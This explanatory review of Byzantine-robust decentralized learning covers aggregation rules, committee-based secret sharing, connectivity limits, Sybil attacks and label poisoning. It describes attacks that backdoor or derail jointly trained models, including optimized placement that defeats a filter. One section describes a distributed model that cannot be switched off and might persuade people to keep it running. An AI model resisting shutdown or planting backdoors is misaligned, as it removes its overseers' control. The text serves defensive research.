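Suppose the server's update is (1, 0), two honest participants send (2, 0) and (3, 4), and an attacker sends (−50, 0). The weights are 1, 0.6 and 0. After rescaling, the honest updates are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their weighted average is (0.85, 0.3). A thousand more attackers sending (−50, 0) would not change this average, whereas a median fails once attackers are in the majority. An attacker can still get some influence by sending an update that points roughly the same way as the server's.

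Without a server, somebody still has to supply the reference. One peer could publish a reference update every round, but the others would depend on that peer much as they would on a server. If every peer has a copy of the clean examples instead, malicious peers can test an attack on their copies before launching it. Everyone also has to trust whoever chose and labelled the examples. Raynal and colleagues consider it hard to obtain a clean test set that represents every peer's data.

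Each peer could use its own data as the reference, much as FedSharp's devices do when they choose between models. This requires no trust in anyone else, but a hospital with unusual patients might give little weight to good updates from other hospitals.

Still, agreeing once on a public set of examples is a smaller requirement for peers than trusting a server throughout training. Such agreement is more practical for recognizing digits than for diagnosing a rare disease from private scans.

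### Who enforces the fines

Payment schemes need someone to enforce them. Chen and Wang assume that a peer pays what it owes, and iDML takes a cheating peer's deposit only if most validators reject that peer's work. A fine may not deter anyone if the people who impose it can gain by waiving it.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz raised the general problem in 1972. Lancashire (2026), in *Beyond Hurwicz*, interprets him as holding that if participants can mislead others about their preferences, incentive compatibility requires an outside authority to punish them. Lancashire argues that a working scheme must include a cost that participants have to bear and cannot neutralize from within. A court can impose such a cost because it has no stake in the outcome. The electricity that Bitcoin miners use to compete for new coins also qualifies, because no vote can recover it. Lancashire classes slashing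 as a mixed case because it still relies partly on outside governance.

So far this supports the sceptics, but Lancashire argues that Hurwicz's conclusion doesn't apply to every kind of scheme. The right amount of enforcement, S, minimizes

K(S) + R(S, τ)

where K is the cost of enforcement, R is the remaining risk of cheating, and τ is how far participants can trust each other. More trust means that less enforcement is needed. Nobody can find τ by asking, because a cheat would claim to be trustworthy in order to weaken the penalties.

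In Lancashire's solution, enforcement can adjust to what participants do, without an outside authority. Participants can rely on the scheme's protection or make cheaper private deals outside it at their own risk, and they have to commit money or other resources before they know the outcome. If many choose private deals, the scheme is spending too much on protection. If they avoid such deals, it may need to spend more.

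*Beyond Hurwicz* deliberately gives no proof that participants would settle into this behaviour. Lancashire argues that a formal model would have to treat trust as measurable, which the scheme is designed to avoid. The worked example is Saito, a blockchain project that also hosts some of Lancashire's earlier work. The argument gives reason to doubt that an outside authority is always necessary, but it doesn't give designers of training networks a tested way to do without one.

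### Who can switch the model off

A server's owner can also stop the training or shut down the finished model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* considers a very large model spread over many paid participants, none of whom can do either alone. The model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts.

Suppose the network divides a model into 8 stages and keeps 10 copies of each, with each copy on its own machine. The model stops only if some stage loses all 10 copies. If half of the 80 machines left at random, the chance of this would be less than 1%, though the model would run more slowly. New machines might also join, and a model capable of influencing people could help persuade them to contribute machines.

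Payments make the problem worse, because participants earn more as the model becomes more useful, and so give up more by leaving.

Better checking protects training from saboteurs, but it can also make a dangerous training run harder to stop. If auditors recompute only some of the work and punish cheats by taking their deposits, outsiders could derail the run by repeatedly joining, sending bad gradients and losing their deposits. This would be expensive, but a government might think it worth the money. If the network could check all work almost perfectly with little extra computation, the outsiders might have to physically cut its communications instead.

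*Protocol Learning* nevertheless concludes that decentralization would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. Its reasons include public training methods, shared control and less pressure on companies to race each other. These might make a dangerous model less likely, but they don't provide a way to stop one. Stopping a model is hardly a problem when ten hospitals run a diagnostic model on their own machines, because each hospital can stop using its copy.

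### A committee in place of the server

Peers can answer the sceptics' first argument by doing the server's calculation jointly, so that nobody sees anyone else's update. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol for this in *GISKARD*. They also object to servers because whoever runs one chooses the training objective, the model's design and the aggregation rule.

The protocol relies on secret sharing. To hide a number, a peer draws a random line whose height at zero is that number, and sends each committee member a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the height at zero, but any two reveal it. (Giskard uses curves of higher degree, so more members would have to collude.)

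Committee members can add hidden numbers without seeing them. For example, one peer hides a 1 in the line 1 + 4x and sends three members one value each, 5, 9 and 13, taken at x = 1, 2 and 3. Another peer hides a 0 in the line 2x and sends the same members 2, 4 and 6. Each member adds the two values it received, which gives 7, 13 and 19. These sums lie on the line 1 + 6x, whose value at x = 0 is 1, the correct total.

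Giskard uses this to find the median of each parameter by counting:

1. A top committee announces a guess for the median.
2. Each peer writes down 1 if its own value is at or below the guess and 0 otherwise. It secretly shares this answer, b, among the members of its local committee.
3. The members jointly compute b × (1 − b), which is zero only if b is 0 or 1. They replace any other answer with 0 and add up the rest.
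4. The local committees pass their totals, still hidden, up a tree of committees. The top committee adds random noise and reveals the overall count.
5. If the count is more than half the number of peers, the next guess is lower. Otherwise it is higher.

Suppose five peers hold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 98, and they search between 0 and 128. The first guess is 64, and four peers answer 1, so the next guess is 32. Without noise, the search converges to 3. The peer with 98 can change each count by at most one, whatever it sends.

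To form the committees, the peers run a protocol that gives them a shared random seed. Public formulas turn the seed into committee memberships, so attackers can't choose which committees they join. The peers keep these committees throughout training. Fewer than a quarter of all peers may be malicious, and the same limit applies inside each committee. In Touat and colleagues' calculations, the committees are large enough that the chance of breaking this limit is about one in a trillion.

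Each peer's update and answers stay private, and so do the lower committees' totals. Everyone can learn the noisy counts and the resulting median. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the published results can depend on any one peer's data. An attacker therefore loses the powers that make the override attack possible. It can't see individual updates or send different peers different versions of its own, and it has one vote among all the peers instead of one among a few neighbours.

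### What the committee costs

Touat and colleagues tested the accuracy of the resulting models without running the cryptography. With 25 of 100 peers malicious, the median worked well on MNIST as long as the peers' data were not too different. Under the inner product manipulation attack, accuracy was 93% with moderately uneven data but fell to 18% when about half of the peers each had at least three quarters of their images from a single class. Another robust rule, CAF, reached 97% in that setting, but it would be too demanding to compute in secret.

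The joint calculation does have an advantage when peers want differential privacy. If each peer adds noise to its own update, the honest updates spread out and malicious ones become harder to detect. Giskard adds noise only to the counts. In a test with 11,850 peers, 24% of them malicious, it reached 63.1% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 16.0% for CAF with noise on every update. However, the privacy limit in this comparison was very loose.

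Communication is a much bigger obstacle. Touat and colleagues estimated it from a model and did not measure it on a network. With 10% of the peers malicious, the busiest peer in a network of 1,000 would have to send and receive 392 gigabytes to find the median of a single number. In a network of a million, it would be 1.99 terabytes. That is only about five times as much data for a thousand times as many peers, and having one committee serve everyone would require far more. But at one gigabit per second, moving the data would take about 52 minutes in the smaller network and 4.4 hours in the larger one.

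The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so on these figures even a small neural network is impractical. It also rises steeply as the malicious share of peers approaches a quarter, because the committees have to be larger. With a million peers, 20% of them malicious, the busiest peer would handle 3.09 petabytes.

The security proof assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that the attackers are fixed before the draw. It doesn't cover someone who bribes members of the top committee after learning who they are, even though the same members serve throughout training. Peers also need cryptographic keys that prove who they are, and somebody has to issue them. An attacker who obtained enough keys under different names could exceed the limit of a quarter.

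## How many malicious peers a network can bear, and where they sit

Giskard works as long as fewer than a quarter of all peers are malicious. A limit of this kind makes sense when a lottery decides who works with whom, or when every peer hears from every other. In a sparse network, the malicious share of all peers is a poor measure of their influence. He et al. call it irrelevant, because a malicious peer can send a different message along each of its links. Its influence depends on how much weight honest peers give to those links, and on how easily information can travel between honest peers without passing through it.

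### One attacker between two groups

He and colleagues prove the point with a network shaped like a dumbbell. Suppose two groups, A and B, have 100 honest peers each. Every peer is linked to all the others in its group, but only one link joins A to B. A single malicious peer has one link into each group, which gives it 2 of the network's 9,903 links. Each honest peer holds either 0 or 1, and the goal is for each of them to compute the average of the honest peers' values.

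Everyone in A holds 0. Now compare two situations:

- Everyone in B also holds 0, so the true average is 0. The attacker tells A that it belongs to another group of 100 peers who all hold 1, and makes up the messages such a group would send.
- Everyone in B holds 1, so the true average is 0.5. The attacker pretends to belong to a group who all hold 0.

The two situations look the same to the peers in A. They see one link to a group of zeros and another to a group of ones, and they can't tell which group is real. They therefore have to give the same answer in both cases. Their best answer is 0.25, which is off by 0.25 either way.

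This holds for any rule the peers use, however long they run it. Larger groups don't reduce the error, even with 1,000 peers in each group, when the attacker is one peer in 2,001. In classic results on agreement between computers, agreement is possible when fewer than a third of them are malicious, so the shape of this network makes the problem far worse.

The proof relies on the attacker being able to invent a group of peers. If the peers in A had a list of all real participants and could check their signatures, they would recognise the fake ones. He et al. rule this out because it would require every peer to have a unique identity known to all the others, which they consider unrealistic in a general network.

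Adding links between the groups is the other remedy. He et al. trained on a dumbbell network without attackers, with the digits 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other. With trimmed mean or the geometric median, accuracy in the first group stuck at 50% because its peers discarded the only message from the second. ClippedGossip did as well as plain gossip. One extra random link between the groups raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, and ClippedGossip and plain gossip both converged faster. Trimmed mean and the geometric median stayed at 50% until the peers also averaged incoming models in random batches before applying the aggregation rule.

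### A limit set by connectivity

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, an early version of their paper on CS+, looked for a general limit. They asked very little of a rule: after the peers communicate, the honest ones must be closer to their original average than before, measured by the mean squared distance. A rule that fails this test is no better than not communicating at all. They proved that no rule can pass it on every network once

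2b ≥ μ₂

Here b is again the largest total weight of malicious neighbours for any honest peer, and μ₂ is the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network.

The proof uses three groups of equal size. Each peer has links to everyone in its own group and to exactly k peers in each of the other two. One whole group is malicious, and the honest peers don't know which. With link weights of 1, each honest peer then has k malicious neighbours, and μ₂ works out at 2k, which is exactly at the limit. The argument has two steps:

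1. Suppose everyone in group 1 holds 0, and hears 0 from group 2 and 6 from group 3. If group 3 is the malicious one, all the honest peers already agree, and any movement would take them away from their average. The rule must therefore keep group 1 at 0.
2. Now suppose groups 1 and 2 are honest and hold 0 and 6. Malicious group 3 reports 0 to group 1 and 6 to group 2. Each honest group again hears one group that agrees with it and one that doesn't, so neither moves. They stay at 0 and 6, although their average is 3.

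The size of the groups makes no difference. With 100 peers in each and k = 1, every honest peer has 100 honest neighbours and only one malicious one, yet the two honest groups still can't reach agreement. Nearly all of a peer's honest neighbours are in its own group and give it no new information. Its only sources of information about the other honest group are one honest link and one malicious link.

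CS+, which shortens the largest differences between a peer's model and its neighbours', has a guarantee when 4b < μ₂, about half of what the limit allows. The paper's 2024 version gave a guarantee almost exactly up to the limit, but the 2025 version gives this weaker one. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether any rule that peers can compute would reach the limit.

Here is what the two conditions mean for three networks in which every link has a weight of 1:

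| Honest part of the network | μ₂ | Most malicious neighbours per peer below the limit | Most covered by the CS+ guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten peers, all linked to each other | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Two groups of 13, each peer with 8 links to the other group | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Ten peers in a ring | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

When all peers are linked, μ₂ equals the number of honest peers. The limit then becomes the classic requirement that fewer than a third of all peers are malicious, while CS+ requires fewer than a fifth. With 100 honest peers in such a network, CS+ allows 24 malicious peers, while the condition for an earlier rule, iterative outlier scissor (IOS) by Wu, Chen and Ling, allows one.

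The ring is at the other extreme. Cutting two links can split it in half, so μ₂ is tiny and neither condition holds with even one malicious neighbour.

A network beyond the limit won't necessarily fail. The proof constructs one bad network for each value of b, and Gaucher and colleagues note that other networks may tolerate more. A proof based on another property of the graph might show this. ClippedGossip, for example, succeeded far beyond the limit in the ring of five honest peers, although those peers had similar data and so needed less information from each other.

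Peers also have difficulty finding out which side of the limit they are on, because μ₂ depends on which peers are malicious. In a line of three peers, if an end peer is malicious, the other two are still linked and μ₂ is 2. If the middle peer is malicious, the other two are cut off from each other and μ₂ is 0. Peers who know the whole layout could calculate the worst case, but a peer who sees only its neighbours can't.

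### Pushing the network apart

An attacker can exploit weak connections by driving honest peers away from each other. He and colleagues designed an attack called Dissensus for this purpose. The attacker works out which way a peer's honest neighbours would pull it, and pulls the other way. It sends peer i the model

x_i − ε · (1/δ_i) Σ_k W_ik (x_k − x_i)

where the sum runs over i's honest neighbours, δ_i is the total weight of its malicious ones, and ε sets the strength of the attack.

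With ε = 1, the result is the same as in the sandtrap example, where the attacker sends 4 to a peer that holds 3 and has an honest neighbour holding 2. With ε = 2, the attacker sends 5, and if the peer takes the plain average, it moves from 3 to 3.33, away from its honest neighbour.

He and colleagues tested the Dissensus attack against ClippedGossip on a dumbbell network of two groups, with attackers connected to one peer in each group. The more weight the attackers had, the worse the models became. When that weight was large, averaging the models of all the honest peers gave a worse result than averaging within one group, evidently because the two groups had drifted towards different solutions.

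Dissensus is designed around a single round, while Gaucher and colleagues' Spectral Heterogeneity attack is designed around many. It uses the eigenvector of μ₂, called the Fiedler vector, which assigns each peer a number. These numbers are positive on one side of the network's weakest point and negative on the other. The attackers push the two sides in opposite directions, moving each peer in proportion to its number.

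The two attacks differ clearly in the earlier example of two groups of three, joined by a single link, in which one group holds 0 and the other 6. Only the two linked peers have an honest neighbour who disagrees with them, so Dissensus pushes only those two apart. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes everyone in the first group down and everyone in the second group up, and pushes the two linked peers a little over half as hard as the rest. This does more lasting damage because a linked peer that returns towards the middle no longer finds its own group waiting there. (Both attacks need malicious neighbours next to the peers they push.)

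CS+ withstood this attack in Gaucher and colleagues' MNIST test. The test used the network from the table with two groups of 13, and gave each honest peer from 1 to 11 malicious neighbours, reaching well past both the CS+ guarantee and the limit. For each victim, the attackers searched for the push size that distorted its update most. Spectral Heterogeneity harmed IOS, the geometric trimmed sum and ClippedGossip with its practical radius more than Dissensus or "A Little Is Enough" did.

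The trimmed sum tends to discard honest differences, which is especially harmful in this network because the largest ones come from the other group. A peer can lose up to b of its eight honest links to that group.

The layout comes from Gaucher and colleagues' impossibility proof, so it is meant to be hard. The results are better evidence for their ranking of the rules than for how many attackers a real network could tolerate.

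### Choosing whom to corrupt

Tests of defences rarely let attackers choose their positions. For example, He and colleagues linked their attackers to randomly chosen honest peers. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) examines how much more damage the same number of attackers can do if they choose the best positions.

There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 peers out of 50, and training a model for each would take far too long. Gabrielli and Tolomei instead calculate a score from the graph alone:

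Φ = (1/H) Σ_t Σ_i Σ_k (Wᵗ)_ik

The sums run over the rounds t = 1 to T, the H honest peers i and the malicious peers k. (Wᵗ)_ik is the weight of peer k's model in peer i's model after t rounds of plain gossip, including what reaches i through other peers. The score is the average honest peer's total exposure to the malicious peers.

In the earlier line of three peers, with link weights of 1/3 and two rounds, a malicious peer scores 0.39 at one end and 0.67 in the middle. To find good places in a larger network, the attacker picks peers one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. It then swaps peers in and out until no single swap raises the score.

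In the main tests, 50 peers trained on MNIST for 30 rounds with plain gossip averaging, and 5 of them were malicious. Gabrielli and Tolomei used six types of network, all with an average of roughly four or five neighbours per peer. In one attack, the malicious peers planted a backdoor that made the model read any digit as 0 if the image had a small white square in the corner. These are the average success rates on honest peers' models for four of the networks:

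| Network | Random places | Peers with the most links | Peers far apart | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small groups in a ring | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| A few hubs with many links | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| A dense core with a sparse edge | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Points linked to nearby points | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

Position matters most where a few peers are much better connected than the rest. In the ring of small groups, positions are fairly similar, so an attacker who chooses peers at random does nearly as well as one who makes the best choice. Simple rules for choosing which peers to take over work on some networks and fail on others. For example, taking over the peers with the most links works well when there are hubs, but does slightly worse than choosing at random among points linked to their neighbours. Results varied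 enough between the five runs to make small differences in the table unreliable.

A cruder attack, which added the same large error to every malicious model, showed a similar pattern. In the network with a dense core, it lowered accuracy by 13.1 percentage points when the malicious peers were in random places and by 20.8 points when they were in the best places.

Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested BALANCE, the filter that did well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With BALANCE, a peer accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the peer's own model. Gabrielli and Tolomei copied two networks of 20 peers from the original evaluation of BALANCE, each with 4 attackers, and changed only which peers were malicious. This raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% on the random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on the ring.

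At the start, the filter accepted any model whose distance from the peer's own was at most 1.5 times the length of the peer's own model, which is loose enough for a backdoor to fit easily. In some cases the backdoor spread further with the filter than with plain averaging. Stricter rules might do better, but Gabrielli and Tolomei didn't test CS+ or ClippedGossip.

The attacker they assume also knows the whole network, which never changes, and can take over any peer. This is a fair model of a hacker with a map of the links between ten hospitals, but it fits less well when strangers join and leave the network.

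### Drawing new partners every round

If the links change at random in every round, an attacker has no good position to choose. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* uses this idea in Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL). In each round, every peer takes a training step, asks s other peers chosen at random for their models, and combines these with its own using a robust rule. In the experiments, this rule replaced each model with an average of the models closest to it, then took a trimmed mean.

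It matters that peers request models, because if senders chose the recipients, the attackers could send their models to every honest peer in every round.

An unlucky peer may still draw many attackers. Suppose there are 100 peers, 10 of them malicious, and each draws 15 others every round. An average draw contains about 1.5 attackers, but the 90 honest peers make 18,000 draws over 200 rounds, and the method has to withstand the worst one. The researchers estimated by simulation that the worst draw would contain 7 attackers. Those 7 would be 44% of the 16 models the peer combines, including its own, which is just under the 50% at which any robust rule fails. With more than 10 malicious peers, the worst draw would reach 50%.

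RPEL therefore tolerates a smaller share of attackers than a network in which all peers exchange models, but it needs far fewer messages. In this example, the peers send 1,500 models per round instead of 9,900. For a fixed malicious share, the number of draws each peer needs grows only logarithmically with the number of peers. If the peers' data differ, there is still an error floor of the same order as the lowest achievable with a trusted server.

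RPEL reached high accuracy on MNIST under three attacks, both in this setting and with 30 peers, 6 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, with 3 malicious peers out of 20, it reached nearly 75% accuracy when each peer drew 6 others, and did no better when each drew all 19.

The researchers also compared RPEL with CS+, ClippedGossip and the geometric trimmed sum, which ran on fixed random networks with the same number of model exchanges. Under the Dissensus and "A Little Is Enough" attacks, RPEL was more accurate on MNIST, especially when each peer had few partners, and its least accurate honest peer also did better. The attackers in the fixed networks were placed at random. If they had chosen their positions, a peer using CS+ would have had to assume that all of them might be its neighbours, and would have clipped many more honest models.

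For very large networks, the evidence comes from simulating the draws without training a model. With 100,000 peers, 10,000 of them malicious, 30 draws per peer were enough to give every honest peer an honest majority in all 200 rounds. However, the calculated chance that at least one honest peer draws 16 or more attackers during such a run is about 6%. A few more draws per peer would make this much less likely.

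RPEL can't be used on sparse networks, because any peer must be able to reach any other. Attackers may also slow down training by answering late, and RPEL has no solution for this when honest peers can be slow too. To draw partners at random, a peer also needs a list of all participants, and an attacker who registers under 1,000 names appears on that list 1,000 times.

### One attacker with many names

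All these limits involve counting participants or their links, and an attacker can inflate the count by creating several identities (a Sybil attack). In the fully linked network of ten honest peers, an attacker with five identities reaches the limit. In the RPEL example with 90 honest peers, 11 identities are too many.

A fake peer does no harm until an honest peer accepts a link from it. The attacker in the dumbbell proof invents 100 peers, but each group still has only one malicious link. The number of fake peers therefore doesn't matter to peers who accept links only from people they know in some other way. However, a network built this way will probably have few links, and so a low μ₂.

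John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) first argued that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A peer on a network sees only messages, so it can't tell whether two names belong to one machine or two. It can set each name a task that uses up a resource such as computing time, but if a laptop can pass this test, a data centre as powerful as 1,000 laptops can pass it under 1,000 names. The peers also have to test all names at the same moment, or one machine could take the test for one name after another. Letting accepted peers vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because false peers can vouch for each other.

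The usual remedies make identities hard to acquire or tie them to something that is hard to duplicate. Gorbunov and colleagues require work for each identity through a probation period, in which newcomers must compute correct gradients for some time before anyone uses the results. The limit on malicious peers then becomes a limit on the attacker's share of computing power, which helps only if honest participants have enough computing power themselves.

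A stake does the same with money. If each name requires a deposit of 100 coins, an attacker must deposit 500 coins for the five names in the example. An attacker who escapes detection gets the deposits back, so the deterrent depends on how reliably the network detects attacks. The ten honest peers must also deposit 1,000 coins in total, which may be harder for them than depositing 500 is for a rich attacker.

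Proof of personhood gives each person one credential. Borge and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people could collect these at gatherings, since nobody can attend two at the same time. This stops one person from collecting a thousand credentials, but not from buying or borrowing other people's. It also suits volunteers better than organisations, because a hospital isn't a person and a company could send all its staff. Ten hospitals that already know each other can more easily agree on a list of members before training starts and refuse messages from anyone else.

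## Whether honest error and unusual data can be told from attack

A fixed list of members keeps strangers out, but peers may still ignore honest members. He and colleagues ran a dumbbell test without attackers, in which one group of peers held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. Trimmed mean and the geometric median discarded the only model that a peer received from the other group. That model was an outlier because it was trained on different data, and models from the peer's own group heavily outnumbered it.

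The same test included MOZI, in which a peer keeps only the incoming models that do well on its own data. Accuracy again stuck at 50%. A model trained on the digits 5 to 9 does badly on images of 0 to 4, so a peer that has only 0 to 4 rejects the one model that could help it recognise the other digits.

ClippedGossip avoids this because it shortens large differences instead of discarding them, but agreement is still slow with a single link. Based on the spectral gap, even plain gossip needs up to 45 rounds to halve the peers' disagreement, or up to 24 with a second, randomly placed link.

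The groups' models can diverge even when their data are alike. He et al. gave both groups the same mix of CIFAR-10 photographs. With trimmed mean or the geometric median, averaging the models within one group gave more than 80% accuracy, but averaging across both groups gave less than 30%, because the groups had converged to different solutions. With ClippedGossip, the overall average was at least as accurate as the group averages.

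### Kinds of label error

The peers in these tests had correct labels. Wrong labels can follow several patterns. *Random* noise gives every label the same chance of changing into any other. *Class-dependent* noise varies with the true class. For example, people often misread a 4 as a 9, but rarely as a 0. *Input-dependent* noise varies with the individual example, so a blurred scan is more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one.

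Random noise usually does the least harm. If 20% of the labels in a ten-class data set are wrong at random, 80% of the 4s still have the right label, and each wrong label appears on only about 2% of them. With enough data, a model can learn the right answer from the majority. Class-dependent noise can remove that majority. A hospital whose software swaps two diagnosis codes mislabels every case of both diseases, and more data from that hospital only reinforces the mistake. Input-dependent errors are concentrated in the hard cases, where correct labels may be too few to outweigh them.

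Label poisoning can produce the same data as an honest mistake. A common test attack replaces every digit label b with 9 − b, so that 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. A peer whose software reads the list of classes, 0 to 9, backwards would hold the same data and send the same updates. Its neighbours could not tell the bug from sabotage, and the harm to the model would be the same.

### How far a wrong label can push

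*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines label poisoning narrowly. The attacker may change any number of its own labels but otherwise follows the training procedure exactly, which limits its power.

Softmax regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows why. It has one list of parameters for each class, and turns an input a (a list of numbers, such as pixel values) into a probability for each class. For one example, the gradient for the parameters of class k is

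(p_k − y_k) · a

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k, and y_k is 1 if the example's label is k and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the label is the first class, the multipliers of a are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If an attacker changes the label to the third class, they become 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, which makes the gradient about three times as long and changes its direction. But each multiplier always lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker can't change a. Peng and colleagues prove that no label can make the gradient more than twice as long as a. A malicious peer that ignores the procedure can send a vector one million times as long as a.

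There is no such proof for neural networks, but Peng and colleagues measured poisoned peers' gradients while training two small networks and found that the gradients stayed within bounds.

Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned peer's gradient and the honest peers' average gradient. If a fraction δ of the peers has poisoned labels, the plain average of all gradients differs from the honest average by at most δA, which is A/10 when one of ten peers is poisoned. If peers can send arbitrary messages, A has no finite bound, so plain averaging has no guarantee.

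### When plain averaging wins

Robust rules have a different weakness. Their error depends on ξ, the largest distance between an honest peer's gradient and the average of the honest peers' gradients. ξ is a stricter measure of heterogeneity than ζ, which averages over the honest peers.

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with a single parameter. Eight honest hospitals send a gradient of 0. The ninth is honest but has all the cases of a rare disease, and sends 10, so the average of the nine honest gradients is about 1.1. The tenth has wrong labels, and its data limit its gradient to between −10 and 10.

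The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values. If the tenth hospital sends 0 or less, the result is 0, and the rare disease has no influence on the model. The plain average is off by 1.1 in the worst case, when the tenth hospital sends −10, and by 0.1 when it sends 0. But if the tenth hospital could send −1,000,000, the plain average would be −99,999, while the trimmed mean would still be 0.

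Peng and colleagues' theorems make the comparison general. With plain averaging at a server, the squared length of the gradient falls to the order of δ²A². With trimmed mean, it falls to the order of

δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)²

They also prove that no rule treating all peers alike can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ².

If honest peers have similar data, ξ is small and trimmed mean has the better guarantee. As their data become more different, ξ grows until it is about as large as A. In softmax regression, ξ reaches that size when each honest peer has only one class, which no other honest peer has. An honest peer with only 3s then sends a gradient about as extreme as one from a peer with wrong labels. In that case plain averaging achieves the best possible order of error, whatever share of the peers is poisoned. Ignoring constants, the guarantee for trimmed mean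 is worse by a factor of 1.6 when 10% are poisoned and 25 when 40% are.

In the experiments, ten peers trained a small neural network on MNIST through a server, and one of them replaced its labels b with 9 − b. The rules included FABA, which repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average, and LFighter, which sorts gradients into clusters and discards the suspicious ones. These are some of the accuracies:

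| How evenly the classes were spread | Labels flipped at the poisoned peer | Plain average | CenteredClip | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost evenly | 100% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Unevenly | 0% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| Unevenly | 100% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Very unevenly | 0% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
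| Very unevenly | 100% | 85.1% | 82.8% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

With very uneven data and no wrong labels, trimmed mean was 14.5 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging. The loss from this defence was larger than the 9.5 points that plain averaging lost when one peer flipped all its labels.

But the paper's title overstates the result. With uneven data and every label flipped, FABA and LFighter beat plain averaging by about 11 points. Plain averaging was also clearly the worst choice when Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on evenly spread data. Plain averaging is reliably better only when the data are extremely uneven, or when the poisoned peer flips only some of its labels and the data are at least fairly uneven.

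### From a server to a graph

In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, the same researchers (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extend the result to peers without a server. They find that the error of ordinary gossip averaging with balanced weights is still of the order of δ²A², whatever the shape of the network.

The liar who repeated 98 pulled every honest peer to 98 because it never moved. A peer with wrong labels does move towards its neighbours, as the rules require, so each exchange changes the models at both ends by equal and opposite amounts. Its labels still distort its own gradients, but those gradients count for only one share among all the peers, even if the peer sits at the centre of the network.

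Robust rules work on each peer's neighbourhood, where the poisoned share can be much larger. Let δ_max be the largest poisoned share in any honest peer's neighbourhood, counting the peer itself. When the data are so uneven that A and ξ are of the same order, the best robust rules of one broad class have an error of order δ_max²ξ², compared with δ²ξ² for plain averaging. Peng and colleagues tested this on three networks of ten peers, one of them poisoned:

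- In the "two-castle" network, δ is 1/10 and δ_max is 1/9. The formulas give plain averaging only a small advantage, and with very uneven data it was among the best rules.
- In a line, the poisoned peer separates the honest peers into two parts. He and colleagues assume that this never happens, because they consider training on everyone's data impossible if it does. That is true when the peer in between can send anything. A peer that merely has wrong labels still passes on what it learns from each side, and plain averaging did best when the data were very uneven.
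- In a fan, nine honest peers form a line and the poisoned peer has a link to all of them. At each end of the line, it is one of three peers in the neighbourhood, so δ_max is 1/3. The formulas then put the error of robust rules about 11 times as high as that of plain averaging. Plain averaging again did best on very uneven data.

These tests included a neural network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with ten classes for each peer. Trimmed mean, FABA and iterative outlier scissor lost a lot of accuracy on the line and the fan. Peng and colleagues don't list ClippedGossip or CenteredClip among the rules with severe losses here. Their lower bound for robust rules doesn't cover those two, because it applies only to rules that always adopt a unanimous majority's value. But both did worse than plain averaging in a simpler test on the fan, in which each peer had data for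 only one digit.

When all peers had similar data, the robust rules did as well as plain averaging or better. In the fan network, for example, iterative outlier scissor did better than plain averaging.

The result therefore carries over from a server to a graph, although the proofs assume that each peer computes its gradient on all of its data in every round. The tests on neural networks used small samples of the data instead, with similar results. A more serious limitation is that the peers must be sure nobody will do anything worse than mislabel data. If the network uses plain averaging, a single peer that ignores the rules could still push it to any result that peer chooses.

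### What an attacker gains by sending anything

Peers who can't be sure of this might prepare for arbitrary messages anyway. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether this is excessive when the real threat is bad data. They proved that if f of n workers have poisoned data, no method of the usual kind can guarantee a loss closer to the minimum than the order of

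(f/n) · ζ²/μ

where μ measures how steep the loss is away from its minimum. Trimmed mean with momentum reaches the same order even against arbitrary messages. On this measure, a defence against the stronger attacker costs nothing extra.

This seems to contradict the case for plain averaging, but Farhadkhani and colleagues let the attacker choose all its data, including the inputs, so there is no fixed limit A. In softmax regression, the gradient is proportional to the input, so an attacker who can enter a pixel value of a million can send a huge gradient without breaking any other rule.

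*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an attacker can steer the shared model to a particular target by sending false gradients that converge over time, it can also bring the model as close to that target as it likes by inventing a data set. The proof covers convex losses and a form of federated learning in which each participant also keeps a personal model. An attacker that invents data is harder to expose than one that sends false gradients, because it can show its whole data set and prove that it did every calculation correctly.

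Arbitrary messages can harm a model's performance on new examples more than bad data can. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, measure this through stability, which is how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training example is replaced. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do much worse on new data than on its training data.

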